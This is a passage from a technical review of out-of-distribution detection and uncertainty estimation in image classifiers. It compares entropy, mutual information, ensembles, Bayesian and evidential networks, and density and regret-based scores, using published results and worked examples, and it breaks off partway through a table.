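The constraints are meant to prevent feature collapse, in which a network maps an unfamiliar image to the same features as a familiar one. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which helps preserve differences between images. Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch those differences. In separating Dirty-MNIST from clothing images, density had an AUROC of 99.9% with both constraints, but 89.0% for VGG-16 and 71.4% for LeNet, which have neither. These networks also differ in other ways. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, removing only the spectral normalisation lowered performance by less than two points, so the residual connections may matter more.

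The 99.9% result on Dirty-MNIST is impressive, but clothing looks nothing like digits. A harder test would hold out one digit, such as 9, and remove every ambiguous image that might be a 9 from the training data. The Dirty-MNIST result does not guarantee that density would identify the held-out 9s as out-of-distribution.

*What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?* (2022) also used densities to sort uncertain images into unfamiliar ones and ones near a boundary between classes. In a Dirty-MNIST test where the unseen images were again clothing, its method flagged all 1,000 of them as unfamiliar and gave ambiguous digits higher boundary scores than ordinary digits.

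Mukhoti and colleagues found much smaller differences on CIFAR-10, where few known images are ambiguous. The table lists AUROCs for Wide ResNets, averaged over 25 runs.

| Score | House numbers (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | TinyImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, entropy | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| DDU, feature density | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Ensemble of five, predictive entropy | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 |
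| Ensemble of five, mutual information | 97.2 | 91.3 | 90.9 |

Predictive entropy beats mutual information on two of the three unseen datasets. One would expect this if curated data hide the weakness of entropy, but it also means these benchmarks give little reason to switch to mutual information.

### When disagreement is a poor detector

Xia and Bouganis (2022) found in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that mutual information can be much worse than entropy for detecting out-of-distribution images. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine sets of unseen images. The most relevant sets are iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants and animals from another source, and Near-ImageNet-200, which amounts to a class split because it contains other ImageNet classes similar to the training classes.

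| Score | iNaturalist AUROC (%) | iNaturalist FPR95 (%) | Near-ImageNet-200 AUROC (%) | Near-ImageNet-200 FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, entropy | 89.6 | 59.2 | 78.2 | 82.3 |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 91.1 | 57.2 | 79.7 | 80.9 |
| Ensemble, average member entropy | 91.7 | 52.3 | 79.8 | 80.4 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 82.0 | 90.1 | 77.9 | 84.2 |
| Ensemble, average energy | 92.4 | 40.1 | 77.6 | 80.5 |

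On iNaturalist, the FPR95 of mutual information was 31 points worse than that of a single network's entropy. On the held-out ImageNet classes, it was only two points worse, and the AUROCs were nearly equal. The evidence against mutual information is therefore much weaker for class splits than for images from other datasets. The energy score's relative performance also differed on the held-out classes, where it had the lowest AUROC of the five scores despite being the best overall.

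Xia and Bouganis explain that members must disagree confidently to produce high mutual information. Suppose five members classify images into five known classes. For an image of an unseen class, each member gives a probability of 0.4 to a different class and 0.15 to each of the others. For an image of a known class, four members give 0.97 to the right class and the fifth gives 0.97 to a wrong one. Each member spreads the remaining 0.03 evenly over the other four classes.

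| Image | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen class, five hesitant members | 1.61 | 1.50 | 0.10 |
| Known class, one confident dissenter | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.45 |

Predictive entropy ranks the two images correctly, but mutual information reverses their order. Each member's prediction for the unseen image had such high entropy that the predictions could not differ much from one another.

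The average member entropy did about as well as predictive entropy in these experiments, even though it does not measure disagreement between members. Xia and Bouganis conclude that ensembles help mainly because their members make different detection errors, which partly cancel when the scores are averaged. The entropy tests of 2016 were motivated by a different explanation, that ensembles help because their members disagree about unseen classes.

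Mutual information did best on ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because a trained ResNet was confident about them. Mukhoti and colleagues got a similar result on the same images with ensembles of three ResNet-50s, where mutual information had an AUROC of 62.4% and predictive entropy had one of 60.3%. This fits the explanation, because confident ensemble members can disagree strongly.

More recent evidence is mixed. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, a Bayesian neural network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images had an average AUROC of 91.2% with predictive entropy and 68.7% with mutual information. Training on 1,000 MNIST digits gave averages of 91.8% and 90.4%, respectively. With 500 digits, mutual information was better than predictive entropy at detecting Japanese characters (86.1% against 75.3%).

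The worst CIFAR-10 result was on photographs of textures, where mutual information had an AUROC of only 56.4%. Detecting 95% of the textures meant flagging 54.9% of the CIFAR-10 images, so the other 45% had lower mutual information than nearly all the textures. For the AUROC to be so low, the flagged images must on average have had higher mutual information than about three quarters of the textures. The samples' predictions evidently differed more on many CIFAR-10 images than on many of the textures.

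The paper attributes the high entropy to the prior. The CIFAR-10 network used a simple Gaussian prior based on pretrained weights, while the MNIST network used a more flexible mixture of two Gaussians. The prior may be the cause, but the two experiments also differed in network design, pretraining and data, so comparing them can't isolate the prior's effect.

Mutual information doesn't always solve the problem of noisy data. Malinin and Gales found in 2018 that both entropy and mutual information failed to separate known from unseen inputs under strong noise. The differential entropy of their network's Dirichlet output, which measures how spread out that distribution is, separated them almost as well as it did without the noise.

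### Do the two parts deserve their names?

The case for mutual information depends on the usual reading of it as epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues argue that it measures conflict between predictions more than ignorance, and object that it is too low for a completely ignorant model. With two classes and entropy in base 2, a model that considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible has a mutual information of 0.28. A model that considers only 0 and 1 possible, and both equally plausible, has the maximum of 1.00, even though it has ruled out every probability in between.

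The measure also depends on where the plausible probabilities lie. If they are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, the mutual information is 0.04, but if they are spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85, it is 0.08. One could expect the same epistemic uncertainty in both cases because the ranges are equally wide. Whether this is a defect depends on what one wants to measure, since mutual information correctly measures how much we would learn from a label about which prediction is right.

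A further objection is that the average member entropy is the model's estimate of the ambiguity in the data, and a model that knows little will estimate this badly. Wimmer and colleagues expected the estimate to approach its true value from below as they increased the training data from 1% to 100% of MNIST or CIFAR-10. In three of four cases, it instead started high and fell. Mukhoti and colleagues had reported that softmax entropy stayed roughly the same as they added data, but they used single networks and, for Dirty-MNIST, at most 10% of the training set.

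Wimmer and colleagues also ran a small test with an unseen class. They trained classifiers to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them irregular polygons. Total uncertainty rose for both methods they tried. With a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around one network's trained weights, nearly all the increase was in mutual information. With a deep ensemble, the average entropy of the members' predictions rose as well. Scoring that ensemble by mutual information alone would therefore leave out part of the increase in uncertainty on the new class.

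Mukhoti and colleagues note that aleatoric uncertainty is undefined for an input that the data source could never produce. A high average member entropy on a polygon can't mean that the polygon is halfway between a tall and a wide rectangle, the way a square is. For detection, it seems best to treat mutual information and average member entropy as candidate scores and test which works, without assuming that either measures what its usual name suggests.

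### Misclassified known images

The network misclassifies many of the known-class images that have high entropy. Flagging these errors is useful if the aim is to avoid acting on wrong labels, but the test counts every such flag as a false alarm.

Suppose a network classifies 4,200 of 5,000 known test images correctly (84%) and gets the other 800 wrong. An entropy threshold flags 1,000 of the known images, including 500 of the errors. All 1,000 count as false alarms in this test, for a rate of 20%. But only 500 of the 4,200 correctly classified images were flagged, or about 12%, and the other 500 flags caught mistakes. Training that raised entropy only on misclassified known images would make the classifier safer to use but could lower its AUROC in this test.

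In the earlier example with five images in each group, the detection AUROC stays at 0.80 whichever known image the network mislabels. Suppose we instead want to separate the correctly classified images from the one mislabelled image and the five held-out ones. If the mislabelled image is the one with entropy 1.10, the AUROC for this task is 22/24, or 0.92. If it is the one with entropy 0.05, the AUROC is 15/24, or 0.63.

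Failure detection means finding the inputs a classifier gets wrong, whatever the reason. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* argues that researchers on misclassification, OOD detection and uncertainty all claim to pursue this goal but use separate tests, each of which ignores important methods or sources of failure. In its large comparison across these fields, plain maximum softmax probability was the best method overall. A specialised method can evidently be the best at detecting one kind of failure without being the best across all kinds.

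A single score may still not be enough. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, evaluate both kinds of failure together and allow a system to use two scores. On the OpenOOD benchmark, classifiers with two scores were substantially more reliable than those with one. This fits the Dirty-MNIST results, where the clothing was detected by density and the ambiguous digits by entropy.

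*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) instead recommends studying errors on known data in isolation. In its experiments, methods with a reputation for better OOD detection or calibration did not necessarily find more misclassified medical images. That is a good reason to report OOD detection and misclassification detection separately, but it doesn't rule out also reporting a joint score. A hospital that sends every flagged scan to the same doctor mostly needs the joint score, while a biologist who uses the flags to look for new species needs to know how many flagged images are bad photographs of known species.

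## Unseen images with low entropy

The opposite error is a confident prediction for an image of an unseen class. A classifier learns features that separate its known classes, and an image of something else can have those features too. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) base a general objection to OOD detection on this fact in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Their main example is a classifier of cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has a feature that distinguishes dogs from cats, the classifier may confidently label it a dog.

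### One feature and two classes

Suppose the classifier uses a single number x, which is normally distributed with mean +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and standard deviation 1 for both. If dogs and cats are equally common, the correct gap between the two logits is 2x, so the best possible classifier is linear.

| x | Probability of dog | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.365 |
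| 3 | 0.998 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 |

An airplane with x = 5 gets a much more confident prediction than a typical dog. This confidence follows from the softmax's assumption that the image shows either a cat or a dog. Under that assumption, x = 5 makes a dog almost certain.

Now suppose that x is also normally distributed for an unseen class, with the same standard deviation. The AUROC of entropy depends on where that class is centred:

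| Centre of the unseen class | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64 |
| 1 | 50 |
| 3 | 8 |

Entropy detects the unseen class better than chance only if that class's centre lies between those of the cats and the dogs. A class centred at 3 is the easiest of these to tell from both animals using x, but nearly all its images have lower entropy than the real cats and dogs.

Real networks may rely on only a few of the many features available to them. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, 2023) proved that when a straight boundary can separate the classes, a network with one hidden layer depends mainly on the one direction that separates them, no matter how many more complex features are available. The networks they trained on photographs also depended on a small number of directions.

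### Far from the training data

Most image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, Vx + a, where the matrix V has one row per class. The network thus divides the input space into a finite number of regions, each with its own V and a.

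Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the predictive entropy approaches 0 when almost any input x is multiplied by a growing number α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the scaled input eventually stays in one of them, where logit k equals α(v_k · x) + a_k and v_k is row k of V. The gap between the logit with the largest slope and each of the others then grows at a constant rate, so its probability approaches 1. The theorem requires that no region's V has two identical rows, and the exceptions are directions in which the two largest slopes are equal. A higher softmax temperature only delays the effect, since at T = 10 the gap between the logits has to be ten times as large to give the same confidence.

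Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the analysis to ensembles, dropout sampling and other methods that average several networks. They had medical data in mind, so they increased one feature of the input without limit and kept the others fixed. Their theorem assumes that each network's V has no zero entries in the region where the input ends up, so every logit keeps rising or falling. The maximum softmax probability, the variance of the members' probabilities, the predictive entropy and the mutual information then converge to fixed values. For a single network, if the entries of V for the growing feature also differ from one another, the probability of one class approaches 1.

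An ensemble's fixed value can be high, though. If five networks each become certain of one class, the predictive entropy is 0 when they all choose the same class, but 0.673 when three choose one class and two choose another, which is close to the maximum for two classes. The theorem therefore implies that entropy stops responding to distance, but not that it becomes low. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such methods can't reliably detect OOD inputs, which is fair if "reliably" means in every direction. In their experiments on two-dimensional synthetic data, an ensemble trained to encourage differences between its members had fewer areas of constant uncertainty than an ordinary one.

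Neither theorem directly predicts a network's output on an image from a held-out class, such as a truck. Pixel values have a fixed range, as Hein and colleagues point out, so an image can't be scaled without limit. In a class split, the held-out images have the same pixel range as the known ones and similar brightness. The theorems still show that the design of a ReLU network doesn't guarantee that entropy rises on unfamiliar inputs.

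Other designs have such a guarantee. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, whose logits depend on distances to the training points, gives nearly uniform predictions far from all of them. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class to a ReLU network and proves that this class outweighs the original ones far from the data. But held-out dogs may lie close to the known cats, where these guarantees don't apply.

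### Evidence from trained networks

Uncertainty scores, such as entropy, maximum softmax probability and energy, measure how unsure a classifier is about which known label fits an image. Li and colleagues, who make a separate claim about feature-based scores, argue that researchers wrongly treat uncertainty scores as a measure of whether any known label fits. As a result, they say, ambiguous images from known classes can be flagged as unseen, and images from unseen classes can be missed when the classifier labels them confidently.

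To demonstrate the second failure, they trained a small LeNet on only the automobiles and trucks of CIFAR-10 and showed it dogs. The network labelled clear pictures of dogs as trucks, and its confidence had nearly the same distribution for dogs as for real trucks, so entropy can't separate the two. This is an extreme case because the network only had to learn to tell automobiles from trucks. When Ahmed and Courville held out dogs and trained on the other nine classes, detection was well above chance.

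The failures are also common in large networks. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three sets of unseen images, with ImageNet's classes as the known ones. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the known images, the maximum softmax probability also accepted 66.5% of the unseen ones on average. Entropy, energy and the largest logit each accepted more than 60%. On pictures of striped textures, all these scores did about as well as random guessing.

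An experiment with text is less relevant to unseen classes. A language model was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It accepted about 95% of the examples from a second dataset, about the same share as a random score would accept. But that dataset has the same three labels and differs mainly in where its sentences come from, so a confident prediction on it may be correct.

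Feature scores measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. A common one, the Mahalanobis distance, is the distance to the nearest class mean, adjusted for how much the features vary in each direction. Li and colleagues argue that it fails for two reasons. The network may never have learned features that distinguish the unseen class, or it may have learned them along with many irrelevant ones that obscure them.

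A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks shows the first problem. It was 95% accurate on those classes, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. The same failure can occur with the usual five-and-five split, which also trains on one of these two classes and holds out the other.

To measure the second problem, Li and colleagues reduced the features of four ImageNet networks to between 32 and 256 principal components, the directions in which the features vary most. They chose the number that worked best on the unseen images, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. However, components chosen for one unseen dataset made detection worse on others, so a user can't make this choice without knowing what kind of unseen images will turn up.

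They also trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unseen images, and called its errors "irreducible". That word is too strong, because a classifier with a curved boundary might use the same features to separate some of the images it misclassified.

### Repairs that Li and colleagues reject

The entropy tests of 2016 and 2017 assessed averaging over several networks as a remedy for low entropy on unseen images. Li and colleagues object that the networks disagree less as the training set grows, because more data leave fewer plausible sets of weights, yet a larger training set doesn't make unseen classes any rarer. They trained a Bayesian last layer on fixed features to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, out-of-distribution detection got worse and approached that of a single network.

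Fixed features make this a hard test for a Bayesian method. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) explains that members with a shared backbone can differ in how much weight they give a feature, but not in which features they learn. Separately trained networks can differ in both ways, so their disagreement might shrink more slowly.

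Larger networks and more training data help. On ImageNet-OOD, the share of unseen images accepted using the maximum softmax probability fell from 77.4% with a ResNet-50 to 56.2% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on images from the internet. Li and colleagues still judge scaling insufficient, because it doesn't change what the scores measure. Even with this network's features, their linear classifier couldn't fully separate unseen images from known ones, leaving an error of more than 5%, and irrelevant features still impaired detection.

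Outlier exposure trains the network to give uniform predictions on additional images. It improved detection of most unseen datasets for a CIFAR-10 classifier, though not of MNIST digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of the known classes that came from other sources or had added noise. Training for high uncertainty on unusual images evidently also affected predictions on unusual images that the network should have classified.

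A related fix is to add a separate class for outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other", but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

Modelling the known data directly doesn't remove the problem either, because a model that fits the known images better can be worse at detecting unseen ones. They fitted Gaussians to the features of ImageNet images, much as Deep Deterministic Uncertainty does, and then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with a spherical one. Detection of unseen images improved at every step, even though the fit to the known images got worse.

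### When ensemble members share a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, such as grass in pictures of cows. If all members of an ensemble learn the same shortcut, they can all confidently assign the same label to an unseen image that contains it, and averaging their predictions then does not raise the entropy.

Networks trained from different random weights tend to learn the same simple feature. In an experiment on synthetic data in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), every network relied on a simple but noisy feature instead of more complex ones that predicted the label better. The networks made mistakes on the same inputs, so an ensemble was no more accurate than its members. Ensembles helped when the data had several equally simple features.

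Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, found signs of the same problem with photographs. They trained ensembles of four networks on the first five CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on CIFAR-100. The ensembles often gave one class a probability above 0.9, which is possible only if all four networks rank that class first. Their method, which trains the networks to agree on known images and disagree on other images, kept most top probabilities below 0.7 but lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. However, the other images came from the remaining five CIFAR-10 classes, so these networks were trained with examples of unfamiliar objects, while the ordinary ensembles were not.

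The opposite can also happen. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) grouped the MNIST digits into three classes (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9) and held out the zeros. In some training sets they added a shortcut by colouring images red, green or blue according to their class. They tested ensembles of three networks on the zeros, which they left in black and white. Without the shortcut, the members disagreed about these images to varying degrees. When every training image was coloured, each member gave nearly all its probability to one class, but the members favoured different classes, so the mutual information was close to its maximum.

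Two details weaken this apparently excellent detection result. The plots show only the 20% of predictions with the least confidence. Three networks that each picked a class at random, with full certainty, would all pick different classes on 22% of images, so chance alone could fill such a plot with complete disagreement. The ensemble was also only 41% accurate on black-and-white digits from the known classes, compared with 97% for an ensemble trained without colours. Its members were probably reacting more to the missing colour than to the unfamiliar digit.

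With a weaker shortcut, a single coloured pixel in every training image, the members began to agree on the zeros later in training. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that members may settle on the same shortcut and show no conflict. The results are probably mixed because agreement depends on whether the unseen image contains the shortcut. A black-and-white zero has no colour for colour-based networks to use, so each may guess differently. A red zero should lead all of them to the class of 1 to 3. Wimmer and colleagues didn't test coloured zeros, but the held-out classes of CIFAR-10 may well include similar cases. For example, ships and airplanes both often appear against a blue background.

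### Is a uniform prediction the right ideal?

This report has so far counted low entropy on any unseen image as a failure, which makes less sense when the image resembles a known class, as a truck resembles an automobile. The rule suits most letters shown to a digit classifier, because a letter usually gives no reason to prefer one digit to another.

Suppose that in the usual CIFAR-10 split, an image of a truck gets probabilities of 0.25 for airplane, 0.65 for automobile and 0.10 split evenly among the three known animals. The entropy is about 0.97, far below the maximum of 1.61. But this prediction puts 90% of the probability on vehicles, while a uniform prediction puts only 40% there. The uniform prediction is therefore worse for someone who wants to know what kind of thing is in the picture.

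*ProHOC* (2025) makes a similar point with the example of a unicycle, which a system should ideally recognise as a slow-moving vehicle because "unknown" alone gives a user little to act on. Its method assigns probabilities across a hierarchy of classes, so an unseen image can get a general label such as "vehicle". *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026) also assigns unseen images to the most fitting level of a hierarchy, and criticises ordinary detection for ignoring how similar these images are to the known classes.

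How strongly a model should favor automobile for an unseen truck depends on the use. Treating a truck as a car is safe in software that counts vehicles, but not in a toll system that charges the two different rates. In either case, a probability of 0.99 for automobile would give no sign that the image was unusual.

The AUROC depends only on how the images rank by entropy, not on how close the held-out curve is to the bottom right of the plot. The truck with an entropy of 0.97 ranks well above any known image whose top probability is 0.99. A method whose predictions sensibly favor some classes can therefore have an excellent AUROC, even though its held-out curve looks worse than that of a method with nearly uniform predictions.

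### Better than chance

Li and colleagues' objection shows that entropy can fail on an unseen class, but not how often it does. In Xia and Bouganis's ImageNet experiments, entropy averaged an AUROC of 86.0% for a single network and 88.2% for an ensemble across nine sets of unseen images. Li and colleagues report that an average of 66.5% of unseen images were accepted, which is still well below the 95% that a random score would accept. Many unseen images evidently have weak or conflicting features of the known classes, which puts them near the boundaries between those classes, where entropy is high.

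Some reported failures also come from the tests themselves. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traced very poor results on one benchmark to a class that the benchmark counted as unseen, although the network had trained on it. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper presents its finding as complementary to that of Li and colleagues, because better labelling of the test set can fix an error in the benchmark but not a classifier's lack of relevant features.

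A detector also doesn't have to work for every possible input. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves guarantees by restricting where OOD inputs can occur, for example by assuming that they lie far from the known inputs. Held-out classes from the same dataset may not satisfy that assumption, but a user can often make a more specific one. A factory that inspects screws can list the foreign objects likely to end up on the conveyor belt and test its classifier on pictures of them. Li and colleagues say this is unrealistic for self-driving cars, which encounter different unfamiliar things each time.

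## What a good curve says about a method's uncertainty estimates

If a method gives higher entropy to images from held-out classes than to images from known ones on several class splits, it is good at detecting such classes. The early papers concluded more than this from their curves. Sensoy and colleagues took curves close to the bottom right as showing that their uncertainty estimates were "significantly better" than those of the other methods. Louizos and Welling had designed their method to approximate the exact Bayesian distribution over the weights more closely, and they offered the curves as part of the evidence that it worked. Their argument also has to assume that the exact distribution would give very uncertain predictions for unseen classes.

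The larger conclusion is still common. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* teaches that model uncertainty should be the "premier method" for OOD detection because it directly measures what a model knows. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) predicts a set of probability distributions for each image and uses OOD detection to assess those sets. It also acknowledges the objection of Li and colleagues that uncertainty about labels is not evidence about where an image came from. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) accepts that objection, so it reports OOD results for interested readers but does not count them as evidence about epistemic uncertainty.

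### What exact inference would do

In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) show that uncertainty from exact Bayesian inference can be useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Their example is a model class that contains only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. Once the data have ruled out h, a Bayesian is certain of g everywhere, including far from the data.

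Neural networks can represent far more than two functions, so the question is whether their flexibility restores the uncertainty. Exact inference is out of reach for ordinary networks, but it is possible in a limiting case:

1. A prior over a network's weights implies a prior over the functions that the network computes.
2. As the layers grow infinitely wide, with a suitably scaled prior, this prior over functions becomes a Gaussian process. The function's values at any set of inputs then have a joint Gaussian distribution, and a kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. The network's architecture determines the kernel.
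3. For regression with Gaussian noise, the posterior has an exact formula. With one training input x₁ and noise variance σ², the remaining variance of the function at x is k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + σ²).

The first term of that formula is the prior variance at x, and the second is how much the data reduce it. Uncertainty therefore increases with distance from the training data if the prior variance is the same everywhere and the reduction shrinks with that distance. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2) in its simplest form, meets both conditions. The kernel of a wide ReLU network meets neither. Its prior variance changes with the input, and D'Angelo and Henning found no way to interpret its covariances as distances.

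A small calculation with one training input at x = 2 and a noise variance of 0.1 shows the effect. For a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and no bias terms, the kernel for two positive inputs is proportional to their product, and here it is scaled to equal the product.

| Input x | Remaining variance, RBF kernel | Remaining variance, ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.006 |
| 2 (the training input) | 0.09 | 0.10 |
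| 5 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

The ReLU network is more certain at x = 0.5, where it has no data, than at its training input. This certainty comes from the architecture. Without bias terms, every function the network can represent is zero at x = 0, so their values differ little nearby. Adding bias terms weakens the effect, but the prior variance still isn't constant.

D'Angelo and Henning also ran networks of ordinary width on small two-dimensional problems. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that comes much closer to exact inference than the usual approximations. The uncertainties resembled those of the infinitely wide networks even at moderate widths. Networks with cosine activations behaved much like the RBF kernel, so a Bayesian network can be designed to have the desired property.

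The evidence from images is weaker. An infinitely wide ReLU network, given 1,000 images of two MNIST digits, assigned much higher uncertainty to a test digit than to a FashionMNIST clothing image. But these were the most uncertain digit and the least uncertain clothing image, so the comparison shows that an in-distribution image can get higher uncertainty than an out-of-distribution one, not that this usually happens.

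Useful prior knowledge can make out-of-distribution detection worse. When D'Angelo and Henning fitted data with a known periodic pattern, a prior restricted to periodic functions gave about half the test error of the RBF prior (0.014 against 0.029), but the model also stayed confident far outside the training range. If the pattern continues there, that confidence is correct, and a test that favours high uncertainty away from the data would score the better model lower.

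### Why the curves can't rank approximations

These results undermine the use of held-out curves to rank approximate Bayesian methods. Suppose the exact posterior of a five-class network would give the held-out images an average entropy of 0.6. Method A gives them 0.5 and Method B gives them 1.2. The curves favour Method B, although Method A is much closer to the exact answer. Without knowing the exact posterior's entropy, nobody can tell whether a rise in entropy comes from a better approximation or a new error.

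D'Angelo and Henning argue that testing new approximations to the posterior on OOD benchmarks creates the "false impression" that the true posterior is a good detector. They criticize a whole line of work for this, including the 2017 paper by Louizos and Welling and the later one by Maddox and colleagues. They suggest instead drawing artificial inputs from the regions where a model is most certain and checking whether they look like the training data. This works in two dimensions but is much harder with photographs.

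Their results show that Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee good out-of-distribution detection, so a good curve isn't enough to conclude that a method approximates the exact posterior well. They haven't shown that the exact posterior of a CIFAR-10 network would detect trucks badly, because most of their evidence comes from regression on small problems and they measure disagreement between functions instead of predictive entropy.

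### Evidential networks after 2018

The evidential network of Sensoy and colleagues had the best curves of 2018, but its uncertainty estimates have since drawn more criticism than those of any other method in the comparison. In the most thorough critique, *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) showed that the training objectives of several evidential methods are nearly equivalent, although their inventors justified them in quite different ways. Each objective fits the network's Dirichlet distribution to a fixed target.

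In the most common version, the target for an image has the parameters

α_k = 1 + p_k / λ,

where p_k is the true probability of class k for that image and λ is the weight of a penalty on evidence. The experimenter chooses λ. For a clear image and five classes, λ = 0.1 gives a target of (11, 1, 1, 1, 1), whose mean has an entropy of 0.95. With λ = 0.01 the target is (101, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the entropy is 0.21. The number of training images doesn't appear in the formula at all.

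This conflicts with the usual meaning of both kinds of uncertainty. With more data, epistemic uncertainty settles at a level that λ determines instead of vanishing, and aleatoric uncertainty also changes with λ. Shen and colleagues confirmed both effects in trained networks. As they enlarged the training set, test accuracy rose while the average mutual information on test images stayed almost constant.

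The theorem describes the best possible fit with unlimited data, and it doesn't match the 2018 network exactly. The penalty in the formula applies to all evidence, whereas Sensoy and colleagues removed the evidence for the correct class before applying theirs. They also used a squared-error loss, for which the target has no simple formula. Shen and colleagues say a similar argument still applies to that loss.

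Shen and colleagues argue that the curves were so good because evidential networks are OOD detectors of a known type. If the Dirichlet parameters are the exponentials of the logits, the negative logarithm of their sum equals the energy score. Training pushes the sum up to about 1/λ on familiar images, where λ is a constant the researcher chooses, so an image with a much smaller sum stands out. In line with this, when they trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on four other sets of images, lowering λ within the range 0.1 to 0.0001 always improved detection. A researcher can therefore improve the detection score by lowering λ, which has nothing to do with how much the network has learned.

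Their proposed fix returns to training several networks, each on a different random subset of the data, so that the predictions vary for a good reason. They then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of those predictions. Its uncertainty does shrink with more data. It was also among the best at detecting both unfamiliar images and misclassified ones, especially on CIFAR-100, but training takes much more computation.

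Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, defend the approach by redefining what its uncertainty measures. They accept that this uncertainty doesn't vanish with unlimited data, but they argue that it isn't uncertainty about the network's weights, because an evidential method uses a single set of weights. They call it "distributional uncertainty", the spread of the Dirichlet distribution for one image, and prove that for large totals S the mutual information is close to (K − 1)/(2S). In their experiments, the evidential uncertainty measure follows this mutual information closely and behaves differently from the disagreement in an ensemble. The close match is weak support, since both quantities come from the same Dirichlet parameters. The difference from the ensemble matters more, and it supports much of the critics' argument.

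*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the method to search-engine clicks, accepts that the theory fails but uses evidential learning as a heuristic that can give a reasonable proxy for uncertainty if training stops early. Shen and colleagues say that practitioners can still use these networks for OOD detection. That seems a fair reading of the 2018 curves. They were evidence of good detection on that task, but it was a mistake to conclude from them that the uncertainty estimates were better.

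### The best detector doesn't need the labels

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that OOD detection can't be a sound test of any method's epistemic uncertainty estimates, because a perfect detector and a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would compute different things.

Detection is a choice between two distributions of images. Let p_in(x) be the density of known images at x and p_out(x) the density of OOD images. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933, no score detects more OOD images at any given false-alarm rate than the ratio

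p_out(x) / p_in(x).

This ratio therefore also has the highest possible AUROC. It contains no class labels or predictions, so changing what the classifier has to predict would not change the ideal detector.

The earlier example, the best possible classifier of cats and dogs from a single feature x, shows how far entropy can be from this ideal. If the unseen class is centred at 0, midway between cats and dogs, the density ratio is largest at x = 0 and falls off on both sides, just as entropy does, so no score can beat entropy's AUROC of 64%. If the unseen class is centred at 3, the ratio rises steadily with x. Ranking images by x then gives an AUROC of 96%, while entropy gives 8%.

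In both cases, more labelled cats and dogs would not help the classifier tell the two apart by this feature. Its epistemic uncertainty, in the sense of uncertainty that more such data could remove, is therefore zero at every x. When entropy detects the held-out class at x = 0, the uncertainty it measures there is entirely aleatoric.

### Regret

Paplhám and colleagues propose to test epistemic uncertainty against a quantity called regret. The regret of a prediction is its expected loss minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction for the same image. Suppose p holds the true label probabilities for an image and q the predicted ones. With the usual logarithmic loss, the expected loss is

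H(p) + Σ p_k ln(p_k/q_k).

Here H(p) is the loss that remains when the prediction is perfect, and the sum is the regret, which is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The table gives three examples with two classes, and the middle one comes from the paper.

| True probabilities | Predicted probabilities | Predictive entropy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0 |
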